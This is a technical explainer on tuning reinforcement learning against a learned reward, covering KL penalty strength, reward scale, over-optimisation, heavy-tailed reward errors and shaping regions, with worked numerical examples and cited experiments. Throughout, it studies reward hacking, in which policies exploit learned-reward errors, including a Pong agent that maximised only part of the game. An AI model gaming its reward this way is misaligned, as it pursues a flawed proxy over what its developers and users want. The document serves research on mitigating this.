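# Tuning reinforcement learning on a learned reward when the true reward is unavailable

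## The tuning problem when the reward is learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy, usually a neural network in current systems, assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains these terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2° of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and, over many episodes, learns to heat the room when it is cold. For a language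 model, the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and a single reward arrives at the end.

Hyperparameters are values chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, the size of the network and the length of training. One complete set of them is a configuration. Reinforcement learning is very sensitive to hyperparameters. According to *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021), engineers usually choose them by training agents under many configurations (a sweep), measuring the return each agent earns, and keeping the best configuration.

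This works for the thermostat because its reward fits in a line of code, but for many tasks nobody can write such a line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. The alternative is to fit a reward function, called the learned reward, to data about what people want and train the policy on it. The true reward is what the designer wants maximised, and no one can compute it during training or tuning.

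### Learning a reward from demonstrations or preferences

One kind of data is a record of an expert doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it, searches for the reward function that best explains a set of expert demonstrations. Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, an ambiguity that Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) call a well-known limitation in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Doubling a reward leaves its best policy unchanged, so in the basic formulation the demonstrations also do not determine the reward's scale.

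Many of these algorithms are also slow, because they run reinforcement learning to completion inside a loop. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoided this by training a classifier, the discriminator, alongside the policy. In the version that *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) sets out, the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert, and the policy receives the reward

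r = −ln(1 − D).

A pair rated 90% likely to come from the expert gets a reward of 2.30, and one rated 10% likely gets 0.11. Training alternates between the two networks, so the learned reward keeps changing as the policy improves. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that Ho and Ermon labelled the expert 0 and the learner 1, while most modern implementations do the opposite. This matters when borrowing settings from older code, because under the old labels the formula above would reward the policy for looking unlike the expert.

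The other kind of data is comparisons. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from pairwise contests:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) is the learned reward summed over clip A or, for a language model, the score of response A. Training adjusts R until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the gap by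 a noise scale to allow for more or less erratic annotators. Doubling both the scores and the noise scale leaves every probability the same, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish large rewards with noisy annotators from small rewards with careful ones.

All of this rests on an assumption about how people choose, which isn't obviously correct. Christiano and colleagues themselves modified it by assuming that 10% of answers are random, because human raters keep making mistakes however large the true difference is.

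### Why the highest true return is not an option

Hussenot and colleagues point out that if the true reward were available for comparing configurations, engineers could train the policy on it directly and would not need a learned reward. A tuning method that keeps the run with the highest true return therefore requires the true reward, which the learned reward was meant to replace.

The argument excludes only a true reward that is cheap enough to use at will. Training can consume hundreds or thousands of hours of an agent's experience, and nobody can pay people to score all of it, but a developer may be able to pay for a few hundred judgements at the end. Christiano and colleagues also found that, on simulated robots, a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic comparisons trained slightly better policies than the true reward did, perhaps because it gave smoother guidance. A learned reward can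 therefore be worth having even when the true one is known, but then ordinary tuning is available and the problem does not arise.

Keeping the run with the highest learned reward is an unreliable substitute for selecting by true reward because of over-optimisation, in which further training raises the learned reward while the true reward falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that can be worked by hand. A model can give three outputs to a prompt, and the learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature.

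| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At first the learned reward looks accurate, because it correctly ranks A above B and C rarely appears. But C has the highest learned reward and the lowest true reward, so a policy that maximises the learned reward without constraint ends up producing only C.

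The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the one that training starts from. Training then maximises

expected learned reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where the KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved, and β is the penalty strength. The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its initial probability times exp(learned reward / β). Applying that formula to the three outputs gives these averages:

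| Penalty strength β | KL divergence (nats) | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| approaching 0 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The learned reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward rises, peaks and then falls below its starting point. Choosing β by the learned reward would therefore mean picking the last row, which has the lowest true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models.

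In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training and none later. On the video game Pong, the learned reward captured only part of the game, and training maximised that part. The resulting agent sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, and it played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

### The settings that matter most

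Most hyperparameters in these systems are standard, but three groups are worth treating separately because they determine how strongly, and where, training optimizes a reward that may be wrong.

The reward scale is the constant that multiplies the learned reward before training. The data don't determine the reward's zero point, and often don't determine its size either, so the practitioner has to set them. Christiano and colleagues normalised their learned reward to zero mean and a constant standard deviation. The scale matters whenever the objective contains another term. For example, a bonus that balances a reward with a standard deviation of 1 has little effect when the standard deviation is 10.

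Penalty strength is β in the table above. A larger β keeps the policy near its starting point, and a smaller one gives the optimiser, in Lambert's phrase, "more freedom to chase reward". In the three-output example, lowering β from 0.02 to 0.005 takes the policy from its best result to one worse than no training. Some researchers cap the KL divergence instead, which restrains the policy in much the same way.

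The shaping region is the set of states where a term added to the reward to guide learning applies. In the standard versions of some simulated robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over or otherwise leaves a prescribed range. Because this ending gives away information about the task, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with a penalty for leaving the range. The size of the penalty is the shaping strength, and the shaping region is everything outside the range. If the range is too narrow, the robot is penalised for wobbles it could have recovered from; if it is too wide, the penalty applies only after the robot has fallen. With a language model, the region may be a range of scores, such as everything above a cap.

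### How much of the true reward anyone can see

Advice on tuning depends heavily on what the person doing it has access to, and the literature does not always make this clear.

Sometimes the true reward is unavailable for tuning. Hussenot and colleagues give three possible reasons. There may be no success signal, it may cost too much to obtain, or using it may bias the result, because a policy chosen with a poorly designed metric or by a prejudiced rater will reflect that flaw or prejudice. Configurations must then be compared using a selection score, which is any measurement that stands in for the true reward. One example is the distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, which did rather well in Hussenot and colleagues' large imitation-learning study.

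Teams that work with human preferences can usually collect a few true judgements, but tuning uses them up quickly. The contractors in the 2017 experiments compared clips a second or two long and needed three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 of computing for an Atari run. A sweep of 25 configurations with 200 comparisons each would use all 5,000 labels on tuning alone. Judging a long report or a program takes far more time, so a team doing that can examine only a handful of candidates properly.

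Researchers who want to test a tuning rule use a gold reward, a known function that stands in for the true reward. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the purpose is to study over-optimisation without paying for human feedback. The gold reward must stay hidden from both the training and the person who picks the settings. Experimenters generally meet the first condition, but they can easily break the second without noticing because the gold scores are in the same log file as everything else.

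When someone chooses the settings by looking at the hidden true reward, the published result shows how well the algorithm can perform when tuned with that knowledge. A user without it should expect worse performance, and Hussenot and colleagues found that the overestimate can be large. One sign of it was that some of their imitation agents, when selected on the true return, clearly outperformed the expert they were copying. The researchers attributed this to the selection.

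Chance accounts for some of the inflation. If 25 configurations are equally good and their returns differ only because of the random seed, the best return will on average be almost two standard deviations above the mean. A user who cannot see the true return cannot pick out that run. Tuning on the true return also distorts comparisons between algorithms, because a fragile algorithm gains more from it than a robust one does, and their ranking may reverse when the true return is unavailable. Papers that keep default settings avoid this problem, but their findings may not hold at other settings, as Gao and colleagues warn about their own reinforcement learning runs, which mostly used defaults.

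### An order of work

Since every look at a true judgement is expensive or impossible, it makes sense to settle as much as possible before looking.

1. **Fix what can be derived.** Normalising the reward needs no judgement about quality. Nor did the rule by which Christiano and colleagues set the regularisation of their reward model: they adjusted it until the error on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error. For the policy they carried over settings that worked on ordinary tasks and adjusted one, a bonus that encourages exploration. Theory can help with the KL divergence too. Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data allows about 2.3 more nats. Their model assumes independent, normally distributed rewards and contains a fraction that practitioners do not know, so it says how fast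 the ceiling should grow and leaves its level open.

2. **Sweep the rest, and keep the sweep small.** Each additional configuration is another chance to produce a policy that scores well on a flawed measurement.

3. **Score the candidates on something other than the learned reward they trained on.** In the example above that reward pointed to the worst row.

4. **Check the finalists with whatever true judgements there are.** These should be fresh comparisons that played no part in fitting the reward. If there are none, the choice rests on the selection score, and it is worth asking which mistake would be cheaper. In the three-output example, choosing β = 0.1 in place of 0.02 loses 0.026 of true reward, and choosing 0.005 loses 0.295. Real tasks need not be so lopsided, but where they are, a penalty that is somewhat too strong is the better error.

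## Setting the reward scale and the penalty strength

Training code usually offers the reward scale and the penalty strength β as separate settings, but the optimal policy depends only on their ratio.

### The best policy for a given β

Take a single prompt. Call the reference policy π₀, the policy in training π and the learned reward r. In these symbols, the objective from the previous section is

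E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over answers y drawn from π. Now define another distribution,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

in which Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r turns the training objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

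The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z. The expression for π\* is the formula we used to reweight the three outputs in the previous section.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels against Z. Multiplying the reward by c turns exp(r/β) into exp(cr/β), which has the same effect as dividing β by c. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and the learned reward scores one of them 2 points higher. At β = 1, the higher-scoring answer's odds become e² to 1, a probability of 0.88. Halving β to 0.5, or keeping it at 1 and doubling the reward, raises the odds to e⁴ to 1, a probability of 0.98.

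A value of β therefore means little without the reward scale. It is simplest to fix that scale once, sweep only β, and record the standard deviation σ of the rewards for the reference policy's different answers to the same prompt. If those rewards are roughly normal, the formula predicts that the optimum lies σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference policy. With σ = 1, that is 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 50 nats at β = 0.1. The standard deviation over a whole dataset is wrong here because it includes differences between prompts, which cancel out of the optimal policy.

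### Where the equivalence fails

All of this describes the optimum, but real training stops short of it. Doubling the reward at a fixed β leads to the same optimum as halving β, but it makes the gradients twice as large as halving β does. Under plain gradient ascent, this has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Adam, the optimiser that Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues used in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), removes most of the difference because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. They also used a fixed limit on gradient size, which brings some of the difference back.

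When β is small, the number of steps may matter more than β does. By the estimate above, β = 0.01 with σ = 1 puts the optimum 5,000 nats from the reference policy. The normal approximation cannot hold that far out, but few runs will get anywhere near that optimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) trained a small summarisation model at β = 0.01. Its gold reward peaked at around 100 nats and then fell as training continued. The penalty did not hold the policy at the peak, so the result depended on when training stopped.

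Clipping the reward also breaks the equivalence between scaling up the reward and lowering β. Suppose the code caps every score at 5 and two equally likely answers score 2 and 4. At β = 1, the better answer ends up with probability 0.88. Doubling the scores gives 4 and 8, but the cap reduces the 8 to 5, so the better answer's probability falls to 0.73. Halving β instead would have raised it to 0.98. Scaling after the cap avoids the problem.

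The easiest mistake to make comes from normalising rewards within a group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the policy produces several answers to each prompt. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes how GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant). Multiplying every reward by 10 therefore has almost no effect. But if the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, its coefficient β isn't normalised, so changing β still has its full effect.

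The strength of the penalty then varies from prompt to prompt, because in the units of the original reward it is β times the group's standard deviation. With β = 0.05, a prompt whose answers have rewards with a standard deviation of 2 gets an effective strength of 0.1, and one with a standard deviation of 0.02 gets 0.001. So the penalty is weakest, relative to the reward, on prompts whose answers get nearly equal learned rewards. That seems undesirable, since small differences in reward are the most likely to be noise.

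Implementations differ in where the KL term enters and whether they divide by a standard deviation. Some subtract the KL penalty from the reward before normalising, so the division affects both and the equivalence still holds. A variant called Dr.GRPO drops the division, so the reward scale matters again. Ackermann and colleagues used Dr.GRPO with the KL term in the loss. Anyone copying a β from another project should check both details.

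### Why the learned reward picks the weakest penalty

The learned reward is a poor score for selecting β from a sweep, although it is the most readily available one. Selecting by it led to a bad choice in the previous section's three-output example, and the same happens with any learned reward, good or bad.

Write t for 1/β. Differentiating the reweighting formula gives

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) (r(y) − E[r]).

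Multiplying by r(y) and adding up over all answers gives the rate at which the average learned reward changes:

dE[r]/dt = E[r²] − E[r]² = Var(r).

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every answer the policy can give has the same score. In all other cases, weakening the penalty therefore raises the average learned reward.

Scoring each run on the full objective, penalty included, does not help set β, because lowering β never lowers the best achievable value. If we recompute the objective of the best policy at β = 1 using β = 0.5, without retraining, the penalty halves, so the value cannot fall. The best policy at β = 0.5 then scores at least as high as that. The two-answer example, with scores of 0 and 2, shows both effects.

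| β | Probability of the higher-scoring answer | Average learned reward | Variance | KL divergence (nats) | Best penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 1.83 |

These numbers don't depend on the true reward. If the reward model had mistakenly scored the worse answer higher, the table would be the same, and the policy at β = 0.5 would give the worse answer 98% of the time.

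Scoring every run with one fixed penalty strength, say β = 0.1, does not show which β is best. The policy that maximises the objective at 0.1 is by definition the one trained at 0.1, so the sweep favours whichever value was used in the score. Real sweeps can depart from this pattern, because a run with a very weak penalty may become unstable and end with a low learned reward. That would be a reason to fix the optimiser, but it is weak evidence about which β gives the best answers.

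The same differentiation shows that the average true reward V changes at the rate Cov(V, r), the covariance between true and learned reward under the current policy. The average rises as long as the policy's current answers with higher learned rewards also tend to have higher true rewards. In the three-output example, the covariance changes sign near β = 0.035, where the average true reward peaks at 0.862. Finding that peak requires measuring the true reward or a stand-in for it, so researchers with a gold reward plot both rewards against KL divergence.

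### Ways to set β without the true reward

One option is to interpret β in terms of human choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two answers is the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by these preference odds. This is why a reward gap of 2 gave a preference of 88% in the previous section and a policy probability of 0.88 here. At smaller β, the policy exaggerates the preference. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and raters would split 55 to 45 between them. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy splits 88 to 12. With β = 0.01, a rater split of 50.5 to 49.5 produces the same result.

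This reading requires that nobody has rescaled the scores and that the reward model's predicted probabilities match people's choices. Held-out comparisons can test the second condition, but only for answers like those in the data, which usually come from the reference policy. Preference odds also measure how reliably people agree, which is different from how much they benefit. Nearly everyone may prefer an answer without a typo, even if the typo barely affects its usefulness. So β = 1 is a useful reference point, and values far below it need a reason, but the model does not make it the right setting.

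Another option is to fix a KL budget and adjust β to meet it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports that practitioners often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. β goes up when the policy has moved too far and down when it has moved too little. A budget has the advantage of not depending on the reward scale. In the two-answer example, a budget of 0.33 nats gives the better answer a probability of 0.88 whether the reward gap is 2 or 200. But a budget that suits 53-token summaries will not suit long reports, because the divergence adds up over tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time).

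You still have to choose the budget. A larger budget always allows a higher learned reward, so choosing by learned reward means choosing the largest budget in the sweep. The ceiling from Aouad and colleagues can only adjust a budget that has already worked when the set of comparisons grows.

A third group of methods changes the penalty during training. A schedule starts with a strong penalty and weakens it. A reference reset keeps β fixed but replaces the reference policy with the current one at regular intervals, so the penalty starts again from zero. By the reweighting formula, a round that reaches its optimum multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β). So k such rounds multiply them by exp(kr/β), as a single run at β/k would. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 should end where one run at β = 0.06 ends. With resets, the total strength of the penalty therefore depends on both β and the number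 of rounds.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this prediction on Reddit post summarisation with Pythia 1B, a small open language model, using a gold reward. They compared a run at β = 0.06 with one at β = 0.3 that had resets every 200 steps. After 1,200 steps the learned rewards were fairly close, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Without resets, no fixed β they tried did as well. A schedule that used β/i in round i, with the original reference policy, came closer but also fell short.

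Resets raised the share of summaries that the gold reward scored above a human-written one in three of four models, from 62.2% to 78.1%, from 68.5% to 76.4% and from 54.1% to 70.2%. In the fourth, the share fell slightly, from 82.5% to 82.0%. The experiment is also the clearest evidence that the equivalence at the optimum is a poor guide to real training, because two procedures with the same theoretical end point and similar learned rewards produced summaries of different quality. Longer rounds generally gave better results, but 400 steps per round took too much compute, so the researchers used 200.

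### What published values of β are worth

A practitioner who has none of this information will probably copy a value of β from a paper. Ono and colleagues report β for four models on the same summarisation task, and the values differ by a factor of 20.

| Model | β | How it was set |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.01 | sweep, scored on the gold reward |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.005 | no sweep |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.1 | sweep, scored on the gold reward |
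| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.01 | no sweep |

For the two smaller models, Ono and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. They selected every method's hyperparameters by how often the gold reward scored the method's output above a reference answer on the evaluation prompts. They therefore used the hidden true reward to choose two of the four penalty strengths, on the same prompts that produced the reported results. Those results may be inflated in the way that Hussenot and colleagues measured, and a user without a gold reward cannot choose values this way. Ono and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune the penalty strength for the two larger models.

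The tenfold difference between the two tuned values may also overstate the real one, because 0.01 and 0.1 are neighbours on the grid and the best value for both models could lie between them. Ackermann and colleagues, working with the same Pythia model, task and gold reward model, searched only between 0.03 and 0.08. Their standard GRPO run finished at the 62.2% given above, whereas the standard run of Ono and colleagues at β = 0.01 finished at 21.0%, after peaking at about 56% during training. We can't attribute the whole gap to the penalty strength, because the experiments also differed in learning rate, sampling temperature and the number of comparisons behind the reward model (about 278,000 against 116,000). But such settings differ between any two projects, and Ono and colleagues themselves tuned β again whenever they changed the amount of preference data. Published values are therefore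 most useful for choosing the range of a sweep, which on this evidence should run from about 0.005 to 0.1 with several points in between.

### The objection that a penalty leaves the objective wrong

Wang and colleagues argue that tuning β does not fix a flawed reward. In their view, a KL penalty only restricts how far training can optimise that reward, while suppressing some real improvements and hiding the question of what the objective should be. The three-output example partly supports them. A strong penalty limited the damage, but no value of β changes which output the learned reward ranks highest.

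Their alternative changes the reward. For each prompt, the method considers every set of scores within a total distance δ of the learned ones and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the same scores. In practice, this adds a bonus to answers that score well but that the policy rarely gives. The method relies almost entirely on the learned reward when δ is small, and spreads probability evenly over all answers when δ is very large. With no KL penalty in the objective, it reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO. Both figures are peaks, so reaching them requires stopping training at the right moment.

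The KL divergence comes back when Wang and colleagues have to choose δ. They set it to a base value plus a coefficient α times the KL divergence from the reference policy, on the grounds that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away. The base value, α and a temperature used in estimating the bonus all need choosing, so the method replaces β with three other settings. Their justification for using the KL divergence is an inequality that also serves as the best defence of the ordinary penalty. For any positive λ,

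average error under π ≤ (1/λ) × [KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E₀ exp(λ × error)],

where the error is the absolute difference between learned and true reward and E₀ is an average over the reference policy's answers. A policy that stays close to the reference policy cannot run into large errors on average, provided that the last term is finite. Whether it is finite depends on how often the reward model makes extreme mistakes.

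### When reward errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the errors have a heavy tail, the last term of the inequality is infinite for every λ and the bound gives no protection. Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as true reward plus error and prove that, if the learned reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average learned reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true reward has a light tail, the true reward of such policies can be no better than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

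For example, suppose the learned reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² under the reference policy, which is a heavy tail. A policy that behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and gives an answer scoring above 1,000 the other 1% gains at least 10 points of average reward. Such answers have a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and making them this common produces a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Giving answers that score above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10 points, but with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. If the reward is instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a light-tailed case, a divergence of 0.08 nats allows a gain of at most 0.4. Under a heavy tail, the reweighting formula also fails, because Z is infinite for every β and no best policy exists.

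A KL budget does not obviously help. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the exploited error is. With the KL divergence held fixed, it can raise the learned reward by making the exploited error more extreme while lowering the quality of its normal answers. Once the learned reward is large, the lower quality barely reduces it. Kwa and colleagues argue, but have not proved, that the true reward will likely end up no better than at the starting point. They are less pessimistic about an ordinary fixed penalty, because only some of the policies that score well are disastrous, and training may not find them.

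Current reward models may not have this problem. The same paper examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Their scores for 16,000 answers written by a chat model were approximately normal. For random strings of tokens, the larger model's scores were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are fairly reassuring, but they cover only two models and measure the tail of the reward, so the tail of the error has to be inferred.

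A weak penalty can also fail when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward grows without bound as β approaches 0 if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. The theorem depends mainly on independence, which they say seems not to hold in practice. In the three-output example, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so there is no tail, yet the true reward still collapsed at low β. Limiting the reward of each answer prevents the catastrophic case but not ordinary over-optimisation.

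### Penalising sharp peaks instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues take the objection further and try to do without the KL penalty. They argue that policies that exploit a learned reward tend to end up on sharp peaks in that reward, where a slight change to an answer changes its score a lot. If the true reward varies gradually, a sharp peak must be partly an error. Suppose two similar answers differ by at most 0.2 in true reward but by more than 2 in learned reward. By their lower bound, such pairs add at least 0.22 times their frequency under the policy to the reward model's average loss on comparisons.

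Their method, gradient regularisation, steers training towards flat regions by maximising

E[r] − γ × ‖gradient of E[r]‖²,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the policy's parameters. At each step the code computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference to correct the update. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, they trained models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A language-model judge preferred the regularised models' answers to the reference answers 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of the time, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% under a tuned KL penalty. The advantage was largest with inaccurate reward models. With the most accurate one, reference resets did slightly better.

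The penalty strength γ replaces β. Ackermann and colleagues used γ = 0.001 for all their mathematics problems, but found that on preference-based tasks it needed tuning, as β does. In one series with Pythia 1B, with a single run at each value, the win rate was 48.7% at γ = 0.0003, 58.4% at 0.001, 55.5% at 0.003 and 47.6% at 0.01. The learned reward can't be used to choose among these values. At an exact maximum of the learned reward the gradient is zero, so the penalty vanishes, and a policy that fully exploits the learned reward remains optimal whatever γ is. The method can therefore work only by changing the course of training before the policy reaches such a maximum.

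Ono and colleagues keep the KL penalty and add a different safeguard. It gives less weight to answers that a small change in the reward model would move from above the group average to below it, and can even reverse their effect on training. On Pythia 1B this raised the share of wins from 21.0% to 60.0%, but at β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with or without the safeguard. The safeguard also has a strength setting, the fraction of answers it treats as unreliable, and they used the gold reward to choose it. The share of wins ranged from 20% at a fraction of 0.1 to 60% at 0.4.

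Gradient regularisation has another weakness that tuning γ would not reveal. Its theory covers errors that form sharp peaks, but a reward model that consistently overrates long answers, for instance, might produce a broad, flat region of high scores. The method could then lead training towards the error. Ackermann and colleagues mention that flat maxima could be wrong, but they did not observe any such maxima in their experiments.

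## Choosing where a shaping term or cap applies

The penalty with strength β applies to everything the policy does. A shaping term or cap applies only in its shaping region, such as states near a demonstration or answers above a certain score, so tuning it means choosing a boundary as well as a strength. How much the choice of boundary matters depends on whether the term changes the best policy.

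### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping adds a term F to the reward at each step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that F cannot change which policy is best if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor on later rewards. The potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number, such as one that gives higher numbers to states nearer the goal.

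The guarantee holds because the added terms cancel over an episode. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). After discounting, the second step adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the first step's γΦ(s₁). If Φ is zero in the states where episodes end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. Multiplying Φ by 10 makes the shift ten times larger without affecting the ranking, so the shaping strength affects only learning. Adding a KL penalty does not change this result, because the shift is the same for every episode from that starting state.

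Shaping terms without this form can reward the agent even when it makes no progress. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, gives the example of an agent that rode in circles while learning to ride a bicycle. If the agent gets a bonus for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, it collects the bonus again on each lap. Ignoring discounting, a potential-based term subtracts exactly as much reward on the way back as it added on the way out.

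The strength of the shaping term still affects how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the shaped agent makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial Q-values (its estimates of the return from each action) include Φ. Φ therefore acts as a first guess that experience then corrects. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the usefulness of this shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to Φ can help. For example, with γ = 0.99, lowering Φ by 10 in every state except the final ones adds 0.1 to the reward at each step before the last.

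*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that people mainly use a learned reward to compute an optimal policy, and that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward it is added to. So if the learned reward ranks the wrong behaviour highest, that behaviour remains optimal after shaping. In the three-output example, where a whole response is one action, a potential adds the same amount to A, B and C, so C still scores highest. Faster learning may even do harm, since the policy over-optimises sooner.

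*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) says that practitioners rarely use potential-based terms and mostly rely on hand-designed ones that may bias the result. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, engineers then spend a lot of time tuning the weights and struggle to tell how each term affects the final policy. Gupta and colleagues propose shaping that fades as a compromise. A designer's estimate of the best achievable return scales an exploration bonus, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state and action. The algorithm also caps its value estimates at a multiple of the designer's estimate. A multiple that is too small can rule out states that lead to the best outcome, while one that is too large rules out nothing. Their analysis assumes a known reward, so with a learned one the method would only find the learned reward's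 optimum faster.

A term meant to correct a flawed learned reward has to change which policy is optimal. Ng and colleagues showed that any term that isn't potential-based may lead to a suboptimal policy, absent further assumptions about the task. Kernels, caps, uncertainty penalties and length penalties are not potential-based, so a badly placed boundary on where one applies can change the final policy as well as the speed of learning.

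### Kernels around demonstrated states

With demonstrations, the natural region is the neighbourhood of what the expert did. A Gaussian kernel gives a state at distance d from the nearest demonstration the reward

exp(−d²/2σ²).

The width σ sets the boundary, and the reward falls to one half at a distance of about 1.18σ. For example, a good state might lie at distance 0.5 and a bad one at distance 2.

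| Width σ | Reward in the good state | Reward in the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000004 | 0 (to 80 decimal places) |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.92 |

At σ = 0.1 the agent gets almost no reward in either state, so it has no guidance until it copies the expert almost exactly by chance. At σ = 5 the bad state's reward is nearly as high as the good one's. The gap between the two rewards is widest near σ = 0.82, but we can only work that out because we know which state is bad. The distance d also depends on the units. If one coordinate is in metres and another in degrees, the degrees may dominate d, so it makes sense to standardise the coordinates before choosing σ.

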